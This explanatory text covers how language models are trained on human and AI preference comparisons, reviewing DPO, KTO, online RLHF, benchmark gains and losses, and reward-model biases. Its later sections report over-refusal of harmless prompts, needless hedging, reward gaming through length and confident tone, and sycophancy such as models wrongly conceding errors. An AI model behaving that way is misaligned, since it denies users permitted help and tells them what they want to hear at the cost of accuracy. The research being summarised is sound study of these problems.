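4. The remaining formula predicts raters' choices from the language model's own probabilities. The training program adjusts the language model's parameters to make the choices that raters actually made as likely as possible.

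If w is the chosen answer and l the rejected one, the loss for one comparison is

−log σ( β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the Bradley-Terry curve. This is the same loss that developers use to train a reward model, except that the language model's probabilities have taken the place of the scores.

Suppose one rater picks the friendly letter. The table shows three training steps on that one choice, with β = 0.5 and steps large enough to make the changes visible.

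| Steps taken | Friendly letter (chosen) | Formal letter (rejected) | Predicted chance that a rater picks the friendly letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 71% | 56% |
| 2 | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| 3 | 48% | 52% | 66% |

The prediction starts at 50%, even though the model writes the formal letter four times as often, because DPO measures only changes from the reference model. Each push is weaker than the one before because the prediction gets closer to the vote. The push never reaches zero, so endless training on this single vote would drive the model's chance of writing the friendly letter towards 100%. If 73 out of 100 raters picked the friendly letter, the pushes would balance when that chance was 65%, the same result as RLHF with the same β.

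#### When the chosen answer also becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. That gap can widen even while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which nobody compared. This couldn't happen if the model had only two possible answers, because making one less likely would make the other more likely.

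Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained small models to respond to a single statement with one word of agreement or disagreement. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. In a larger test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer answers that refused unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

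They found that this happens mainly when the model represents the chosen and rejected answers in similar ways internally. Removing the most similar pairs from the data prevented the fall in refusals, and worked better than adding ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers. A pair of nearly identical answers may therefore waste raters' time and, if developers use DPO, also push the model in a direction that no rater chose.

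*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) traces the problem to the downward push on rejected answers. Researchers are still working on remedies. For example, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a different training step that adds little computation because it makes its extra adjustment only in the model's output layer.

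### Learning from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) can train directly on ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

Like DPO, KTO measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. It then compares this change with a reference point, an estimate of how far the model has moved in general. Training pushes answers with a thumbs-up above the reference point and answers with a thumbs-down below it. If the model makes every letter with a greeting more likely, the reference point rises too and little is gained, so the model has to learn something more specific about the answers people liked. Training also has less effect on answers already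 far from the reference point in either direction. This limits the harm from some mistaken clicks but can also make the model ignore difficult examples that it needs.

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on the same data by splitting each comparison into one liked and one disliked answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. It still scored 50.0% when KTO used only one answer from each pair. In another test, they removed up to 90% of the liked answers and gave the remaining ones more weight, and KTO still did better than DPO. This is useful because an app may collect far more thumbs-up than thumbs-down ratings, or the reverse.

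But their main evidence comes from converted comparisons, and later results are mixed. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models of several sizes on mathematics problems. KTO beat DPO by about two points on the model with 1.5 billion parameters but lost by nearly four on the model with 7 billion. KTO's clearest advantage is that developers can use it when they have no pairs.

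### Cost, stability and fresh answers

DPO needs far fewer computing resources than RLHF. PPO needs the language model, the reference copy, the reward model and the network that predicts scores. DPO needs only the first two, and the model doesn't write answers during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that writing answers takes about 60% of the computing in PPO and GRPO. Best-of-n requires no training beyond the reward model, but it takes more computing every time someone uses the product.

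The disadvantage of DPO in its original form is that all its comparisons are made before training starts, so they go out of date as the model changes. Researchers call this offline training. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers for someone or something to judge. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how much this difference matters by varying how often they replaced the model that wrote the answers with the latest version. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained it separately on chat and on mathematics. A ready-made reward model judged the chat answers, and a program checked the mathematics. For chat, the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for answer length.

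| Training | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Mathematics (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, latest model writes every 10 steps | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| DPO, latest model writes at every step | 83.1 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 58.1 |

Most of the advantage came from using fresh answers, and it made little difference whether the model generating them was updated at every step or only every tenth. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less, and it isn't settled which is better, since GRPO scored higher on a second chat test with a newer judge. Online DPO needs less memory because it trains on two answers per prompt, while GRPO trains on a whole group.

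However, DPO training often went wrong suddenly, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to change the settings that control the size of each step. In some mathematics runs, the answers got shorter until performance fell. In the chat runs, they tended to get longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores.

Li also found that using fresh answers can matter more than the exact formula. With 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 49.1% for DPO, but used two graphics processors per run instead of one. Li tested 19 modified versions of DPO, and none was significantly better than the original. SimPO, one of these versions, was significantly worse with 1.5 billion parameters but ranked first with 7 billion, so a ranking of methods on a small model may not hold for a larger one. Li's data came from problems with known answers, not human votes,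 and some of the differences reflect whether a model wrote its answer in the expected format.

#### When human choices are scarce

In the online runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, a reward model and a program provided an unlimited supply of judgements. A developer who pays people for each choice has a limited supply, so it matters how many choices a method needs. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) measured this for each method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma and simulated the raters with a much larger reward model that Google had trained on real human feedback.

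Their best online method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF with 200,000. They project that the advantage would grow to a thousandfold with a million choices, which is far more than they tested. The methods they tried without a reward model did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their online version.

This is consistent with the good results for online DPO, because there a reward model judged every pair of chat answers and a program checked the mathematics. When human choices are scarce, a reward model lets developers get more training data from each one. In Asghari and colleagues' system, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the simulated rater compared only two of them. The reward model then scored all 16 and supplied extra pairs for training. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026)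 finds that a separate reward model also judges newly written answers more accurately than the scores implied by DPO. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), Liu, Shi and Sun also consider a separate reward model useful when data is limited or the assumptions about preferences are wrong.

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier versions of online RLHF improved for a while and then collapsed. The training signal in those versions pushed one answer in a pair up exactly as hard as it pushed the other down. Adding a small positive number to every signal, so that the upward push was slightly stronger, prevented the collapse. This fits Ren's account of the harm that downward pushes can do, although the two studies examined different methods.

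### Repeated rounds

Developers can also keep the comparisons up to date by working in rounds. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) divides each round into three steps. Developers train the reward model on the comparisons they have, update the language model to score higher with it, and have the updated model write new pairs for people to judge. Those judgements go into the next round.

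In the letter example, if the model writes the friendly letter 20% of the time, only 4% of pairs contain two friendly letters. After an update raises that 20% to 65%, 42% of pairs do. With a real model, the two friendly letters in a pair would differ, so raters' choices could now teach the model which friendly letters are clear and which are too chatty. More votes on the old pairs would mostly show again that raters prefer friendly letters.

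Anthropic worked this way in 2022, retraining its reward and language models about once a week on new choices by real people. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, raters gave the resulting models substantially higher ratings. Shorter rounds keep the comparisons fresher but require more computation if the developer restarts training each time. When Asghari and colleagues used separate rounds, they collected 25,600 choices in each round, then retrained both models from their starting points on all the data so far. In their online version, they instead made small updates to both models after every 64 choices.

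Researchers also tried to choose more informative pairs. They added 100 small scoring networks to the reward model and asked for a judgement on the pair for which the networks' outputs differed most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would give the model almost no information, so the system used "positive" and "Neutral" instead. This method could also reduce the number of nearly identical pairs, which users complain about.

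### How votes affect answers to other prompts

Raters see only a tiny fraction of the questions that people will ask. But the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so when a vote on the heating letter changes them, the probabilities of the model's answers to every other question also change, though often by very little.

Ren splits the effect of one training example on another into three factors. The first is the gap between the model's prediction and the example's target, which determines the strength of the update. The second is similarity, roughly how much a parameter change that affects one prompt also affects the other. The third adjusts for the probabilities the model already gives to possible answers to the second prompt. Training on a vote for a friendly letter about heating should therefore clearly affect a letter about a leaking roof and hardly affect the answer to an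 arithmetic problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to models that refuse harmless requests, where training on one prompt too strongly affects another that merely resembles it.

In RLHF, raters' choices can also affect answers to new prompts through the reward model, which can score answers to questions that no rater has seen. Developers can therefore train the language model on those questions directly. Asghari and colleagues did this after every batch of choices, using 64 additional prompts that raters did not judge. In DPO with a fixed set of comparisons, raters' choices affect answers to new prompts only through the parameters that the model uses for all prompts.

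Training on comparisons in one language can change a model's behavior in others. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO with only English comparisons to make a multilingual model less toxic. Across 17 languages, the probability that it would produce a toxic continuation of a text fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. They attribute this to parts of the network that have the same function in many languages, so changing them for English also changes them for the others.

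Other training has little effect beyond its own subject. In Li's 2026 experiments, scores differed between methods by 19 points on the school mathematics the models had trained on, but by only about half a point on harder mathematics and on general tests. Unwanted effects can also spread. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen answers became less likely even on test prompts the model had not trained on.

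Training on one kind of task can also make a model worse at another. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their model only on chat prompts, its score on the MATH500 mathematics test fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3% and also gave better results on their second chat test than chat training alone. When they trained on one after the other, the model scored 54.7% on MATH500 if mathematics came last and 33.3% if chat came last.

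## What training on comparisons improves, and by how much

Researchers can measure what comparisons add by testing a model just before and just after it trains on them. Many well-known results instead compare a finished chatbot with a base model or a rival product, so they also reflect differences in example answers, model size and pretraining text. If the judges are the same people whose choices trained the model, a high score may only mean that the model has learned their particular tastes.

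### How often people prefer the trained model

OpenAI ran into this problem when it trained GPT-2 to summarise. According to *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers asked raters only to make sure the summaries were accurate. Raters preferred sentences copied straight from the source, so the model learned to copy. This matched the raters' preferences well, but it wasn't what the researchers wanted.

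For its next summarisation project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The contractors compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries by the posts' writers. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons 61% of the time, but those from a 12-billion-parameter model that had only learned to imitate the writers' summaries 43% of the time.

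Part of the gain came from length, because the contractors tended to prefer longer summaries and the models learned to use all the space allowed. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons won about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explained about a third of its advantage over a model of the same size trained by imitation. The rest seems to reflect better summarising in general. The contractors compared only summaries of Reddit posts, but the model summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

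The contractors who judged these results came from the same group that had supplied the training comparisons. The team also couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality example summaries, so the experiment shows only that training on comparisons works better than imitating ordinary Reddit users. It doesn't show whether training on comparisons works better than imitating good writers.

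In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to general requests. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and, for about 33,000 prompts, ranked sets of four to nine answers. Each ranking gives between six and 36 pairs, so the rankings contained at least about 200,000 comparisons. OpenAI had chosen the contractors for their handling of sensitive material and their agreement with the researchers. It generally told them to skip questions that needed expertise they lacked.

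The contractors preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But GPT-3 was a base model, so this result reflects the effect of the example answers as well as the rankings. Comparing InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the example answers gives a better measure of what the rankings added. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time, where 50% would have meant no difference.

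Most of the judges were again the contractors who had helped train the model, though they judged answers to prompts from new customers. OpenAI also hired a second group who had supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The model had therefore learned more than the particular preferences of the 40 people who helped train it. But both groups came from the same vendors, and neither had written the customers' prompts or needed the answers.

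Meta used far more comparisons for its Llama 2 chat model, over 1.4 million, and trained five successive versions as weekly batches arrived. In *Llama 2* (2023), the model's lead over ChatGPT depended on which of three kinds of judge Meta used. Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2 above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from the third version on. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version still had a win rate above 60%, but its lead was smaller. When people compared the largest model with ChatGPT on helpfulness, Llama 2 won 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%.

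The judges did not all see the same prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, Llama 2 did best when judged by the reward model it had trained against and was barely ahead when people judged. The prompts used with human judges included no coding or reasoning. The evaluation also tested two companies' products against each other, so it can't show how much the 1.4 million comparisons contributed.

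### Which abilities improve

Recent open projects publish scores from before and after the preference stage, and the table gives two examples. The first is the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, which Ettinger and colleagues tested. The second is an 8-billion-parameter model from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), researchers trained this model with DPO after its supervised fine-tuning. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones.

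| Test | Olmo 3 before | Olmo 3 after | Tülu 3 before | Tülu 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | – | – | 46.8 | 57.7 |
| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 66.1 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
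| Code (HumanEval+) | 80.8 | 85.7 | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | – | – |

These figures show what training on comparisons can do, but ordinary people's choices might not have the same effect, because the answer that counted as better was determined by model size or an AI judge.

#### Chat and instructions

Both models improved most on chat, by 24 to 28 points. An AI judge awards these scores, and its preferences may differ from people's.

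Training on comparisons has mixed effects on how well models follow exact instructions, such as a word limit. Tülu 3 gained seven points on IFEval, but Olmo 3 barely changed. The version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning fell from 83.9 to 80.6 after the preference stage, then rose to 89.0 after reinforcement learning with automatic checks and to 93.8 after a longer run. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks suits this skill better because a program can count words more reliably than a rater or an AI judge. InstructGPT's raters found that it followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3, but GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions at all.

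#### Factual accuracy

Some of OpenAI's tasks required an answer based only on a supplied text. InstructGPT added invented information in 21% of these cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Elsewhere in the paper, they call this improvement small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

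Training on comparisons can make a model more likely to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, or less likely to add details that a text doesn't support. It is a poor way to supply missing facts, because each pair of answers covers only one question. The gains of two to five points on PopQA are consistent with this.

#### Safety

Safety improves when the comparisons are about safety. Meta had contractors write prompts meant to provoke dangerous answers and choose the safer of two replies. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version of Llama 2 wrote one, while the final version refused. Meta also trained models with different amounts of safety data, from none to the full set of about 100,000 examples, while keeping about 900,000 examples for helpfulness. With more safety data, the worst answers gradually disappeared and average helpfulness stayed the same,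 as scored by Meta's own reward models.

InstructGPT's safety gains were smaller, and its raters had put helpfulness first during training. It produced about 25% fewer toxic texts than GPT-3 when the models were told to be respectful, about as many when they weren't, and more when they were told to be toxic. The model trained only on example answers was the least toxic of all. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

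Olmo 3's safety score fell by about three points, although roughly a tenth of its prompts concerned safety. The score may have fallen because many of the preferred answers were simply the larger model's, which aren't always safer.

#### Mathematics and code

On the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, Olmo 3's score rose from 12.7 to 35.2 after the preference stage, then to 67.8 after training with automatic checks. Part of the first gain may come from longer answers. Training on unfiltered pairs makes a model write more, which gives it room to work through a problem. When Ettinger and colleagues limited how much the two answers in each chat pair could differ in length, mathematics scores fell, but when the researchers tried the models themselves, they almost always preferred the shorter answers.

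Coding scores improved less consistently. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score rose from 35.4 to 49.6, while the 7-billion-parameter version's score fell from 20.0 to 18.8.

When a program can check the result, training on comparisons often improves a model less than the other stages of training do. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model to turn written descriptions of planning problems into mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 9.1% to 34.1%. Adding DPO, which trains on comparisons, raised it to 40.2%, but adding GRPO instead raised it to 58.3%.

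### When comparisons add little or nothing

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) also tested training models to prefer a stronger model's answers to a weaker one's, and found almost no benefit. The models trained included a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, and several pairs of models wrote the answers. Averaged across those pairs, benchmark scores changed by between −0.14 and +0.82 percentage points. The lowest figure came from a small OLMo 2 model trained on prompts its own developers chose for it, so a mismatch between model and prompts doesn't explain the failure.

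One possible explanation is that when one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the model being trained can learn differences in habit that are unrelated to quality. The Qwen2 and Mistral models had also already been post-trained, which may have left less room for improvement.

Ettinger and colleagues updated an older way of making pairs, using better models to write the answers and a better AI judge to compare them, without improving the results. A development version of Olmo 3 averaged 55.4 across their tests with the new pairs, 55.5 with the old pairs and 51.9 with no comparisons at all. They suspected that nearly all the new answers were good, so there was little difference to learn from. Deliberately including weak answers, and always rejecting the worst one, raised the average to 57.4. Adding pairs in which the preferred answer simply came from a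 large model and the rejected one from a small model raised it to 60.4.

More pairs didn't always help either. Scores on the chat test and on a set of logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell, while AIME scores could still improve. Developers therefore have to compromise between skills when choosing how much data to use.

### Training on feedback from real users

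The people in the experiments so far were paid to judge, and models did the judging in the recent open projects, but human comparisons are still available. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 of them in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, covering science, code and several languages, and used them for RLHF. They emphasise a gain of about ten percentage points over earlier results in the accuracy of reward models, not in the language model's answers.

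Evidence from people using a chatbot for their own purposes is scarcer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two public collections of real conversations. The feedback came from users' replies to an answer, such as requests for clarification, rather than from clicks. The researchers tested whether a model learns more from the content of these replies than from knowing only whether the user was pleased. Using the content helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people for testing, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

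This result is discouraging because the longer questions are closer to what people ask a chatbot when they need real help. But the result is about feedback that researchers had to infer from conversations, not about votes.

Other researchers are trying to make better use of conversations. The method in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) combines a user's reply with that person's longer history so that the model can adapt to individuals. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) also trains on users' replies, and attributes the shortage of public conversation data to the lack of an effective way to learn from it. Companies have far more data, including clicks, but OpenAI has not published a test of the same model trained with and without its users' side-by-side choices.

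The best evidence that people without technical skills can improve a language model comes from paid raters with detailed instructions, especially those who worked on InstructGPT. Unpaid users' choices probably help too, since the training method is the same, but they are less careful, and there are no equally good measurements of their effect.

### New abilities or easier access to old ones

*LIMA* (2023) argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. The paper describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen example answers, without any comparisons. People rated the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. If 1,000 examples can turn a base model into a decent assistant, they can hardly be teaching it many new facts or skills.

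InstructGPT offers some support for this view. More than 96% of its later training data was in English, yet it also followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, which it could only have learned about in pretraining. Its reinforcement learning used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining. A good prompt also recovered part of the gain. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given an introduction with examples, chosen after two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best one.

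*Sequent-Prover* (2026) tests this more directly, using logic problems whose solutions a program can check. Given several attempts at each problem, its 4-billion-parameter model solved the same 7,213 problems at least once both before and after DPO. It solved another 25 only after DPO and eight only before. DPO mainly made the models more reliable. They more often solved a problem on every attempt and more often gave reasoning that passed the checks.

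Olmo 3, by contrast, concludes that DPO enabled the model to solve new problems, as well as making it more reliable on those it could already solve. Ettinger and colleagues first trained a development version to imitate the preferred answers alone, and its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they paired the same answers with much worse ones and used DPO, the average rose to 72.9. The model also became more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts.

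That conclusion depends on what counts as being able to solve a problem. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. If training raises the chance per attempt to 5%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 81%. This looks like a new ability, although the model could occasionally solve the problem before training.

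The mathematics of RLHF makes it even harder to distinguish bringing out an existing ability from adding a new one. The best model under the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β). Suppose one correct answer has a probability of one in a million and scores 1, every other answer scores 0, and β = 0.1. The factor e^10 is about 22,000, so the best model would write the correct answer about 2% of the time. Users would see a new ability, even though training only reweighted answers that the model could already write.

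In practice, RLHF would probably never find that answer, because the reward model can only score answers the model writes during training. DPO doesn't have this limit when a stronger model supplies the preferred answers. A model can therefore learn more from these comparisons than from choices between its own answers. When a rater picks the clearer of two letters the model wrote, for example, the choice can only favour something the model has already produced.

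The strong form of the LIMA argument, that a small set of good examples is enough, has not held up well. Olmo 3 had already trained on over two million example answers, and the preference stage still raised its score on the chat test by 27 points. The weaker form, that most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, fits nearly all of this evidence.

Even if training on comparisons only brings out abilities a model already has, it still helps users. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a list in a short program was for, and it answered only about half the time. Someone who asks once and gets no answer gains nothing from the model's ability to answer, and few people will spend an hour looking for a better prompt.

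### Losses on other tasks

Training on comparisons can make a model worse at tasks that raters didn't judge. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings to short texts, and translating from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax" and worry that it gives people a reason to prefer models without this training.

Mixing in further training on ordinary pretraining text reduced the drop in test scores. InstructGPT then did better than GPT-3 at choosing the right ending for a passage but still trailed it on translation and some reading tests, and raters liked its answers about as much as before. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

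Repeated rounds of training can also make a model forget skills. Meta trained the third version of Llama 2 only on the best answers from the second, and the model became worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta then included the best answers from all earlier versions. It reports that this solved the problem but gives no figures.

Other losses occur when models apply what they learned too broadly. As Meta added safety data, Llama 2 refused more harmless requests. It refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. InstructGPT sometimes hedged needlessly, possibly because its raters were told to reward humility. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it wrote that the result couldn't be predicted accurately.

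Scores can also fall because of a technical fault unrelated to the choices. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model made up of many small networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. The model scored lower after a first attempt at DPO. The developers had left on a mechanism from earlier training that spreads work evenly among the experts, and it had changed the leading expert for 54% of tokens. With the mechanism off, the leading expert changed for 5% of tokens, and DPO improved the answers without harming the model's reasoning.

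Later training stages may repair a loss or leave it in place. Training with automatic checks more than made up for the reasoning model's lower score on exact instructions. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed with users' mistaken views more than twice as often after DPO as before it, and that the tendency remained after later training with automatic checks.

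## How people's preferences mislead training

A preference comparison records which answer the rater chose but not why. If raters tend to pick longer, friendlier or more neatly formatted answers, a reward model trained on their choices gives such answers higher scores. The language model then learns to write more of them, whether or not they are more useful. DPO has the same weakness, because it also trains the model towards whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones.

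Training can turn annotators' mild preference for a feature into a model that almost always uses it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that rate to a score gap of 0.64. Suppose a model starts out using lists in 30% of its answers, and lists always score 0.64 higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the optimal model would use lists in about 61% of its answers. With β = 0.1, it would use them in more than 99%, even though annotators chose the unstructured answer about a third of the time.

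This example assumes that annotators chose those answers because they were formatted as lists, but they may have preferred the content. To separate the two, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers so that two versions differed mainly in one feature, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models' rankings differed from the majority's choice in 39.4% of cases on average. They mostly matched for lists, which people also liked, but differed more than half the time for jargon and vague claims. In the training data, answers with jargon had been chosen over answers without it only 54.4% of the time, so the reward models had exaggerated a slight preference.

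### Length and formatting

Length is probably the best-documented of these features. It explained about a third of the advantage of OpenAI's summarisation model in 2020, and later work suggested that it matters even more in chat. Singhal and Xu (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, rewarded models only for length and reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had brought over supervised fine-tuning. Longer answers can be better, since they have room for an explanation or a warning. But if a reward for length alone does nearly as well as a reward model, a higher win rate is weak evidence that the comparisons taught the model anything except to write longer answers.

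In August 2024 the organisers of Chatbot Arena began to publish rankings corrected for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that they added style to the Bradley-Terry formula as if it were another competitor. For length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g × z))

where s_A and s_B are the two models' ratings, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and g is a number fitted to the votes. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, z is 0.02, and for answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33. If longer answers win more often than the models' ratings can explain, the fitted g is positive, and the ratings no longer include that advantage.

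The full correction also covers headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose substantially. The method cannot distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may unfairly lower the score of a model whose answers are longer because they explain the reasoning.

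Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends earlier work to emoji and tone. A language model classified the tone of each answer, and very positive answers beat neutral (calm, factual) ones 64% of the time. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Neutral answers were at a disadvantage against every other tone except mildly negative.

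#### Corrections during training

Arena can correct its ranking after people have voted, but a developer who trains on votes has to correct the reward, which can cause new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted up to eight points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the problem. In runs without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their starting levels.

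Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to score confident answers more highly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference for confidence in five reward models. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

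The same tests showed that some developers had overcorrected for length. On school mathematics problems, several newer reward models were more likely to score a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. An older reward model still favored long answers.

Fein and colleagues found a pattern in each reward model's internal numbers that distinguished long answers from short ones, and subtracted it before the model calculated a score. This reduced the length bias without noticeably lowering general accuracy, and the same technique worked for hedging. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the padded, vague or jargon-filled version lost, and trained the reward models further. The models' average disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

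Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and concluded that none had shown that its correction removed one bias without strengthening another. Thirteen never measured whether a language model optimised with the correction gave better answers. Twelve found better answers but did not check enough other features, and five found worse answers in at least some settings. Testing a correction on a fixed set of answers is not enough, because a language model in training writes new answers and can drift towards some other feature that the reward model overrates. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising a model with the corrected reward, then measuring at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of its answers.

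### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than answer accurately. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy dropped by as much as 27%. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on arguments and poems that the user claimed to like.

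Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons to find out whether raters had encouraged this. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, and used a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though being truthful also helped an answer win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

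In another experiment, crowd workers read a common misconception and two replies, one that persuasively agreed with it and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They could not look anything up, and they were judging someone else's misconception, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

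#### When agreement is justified

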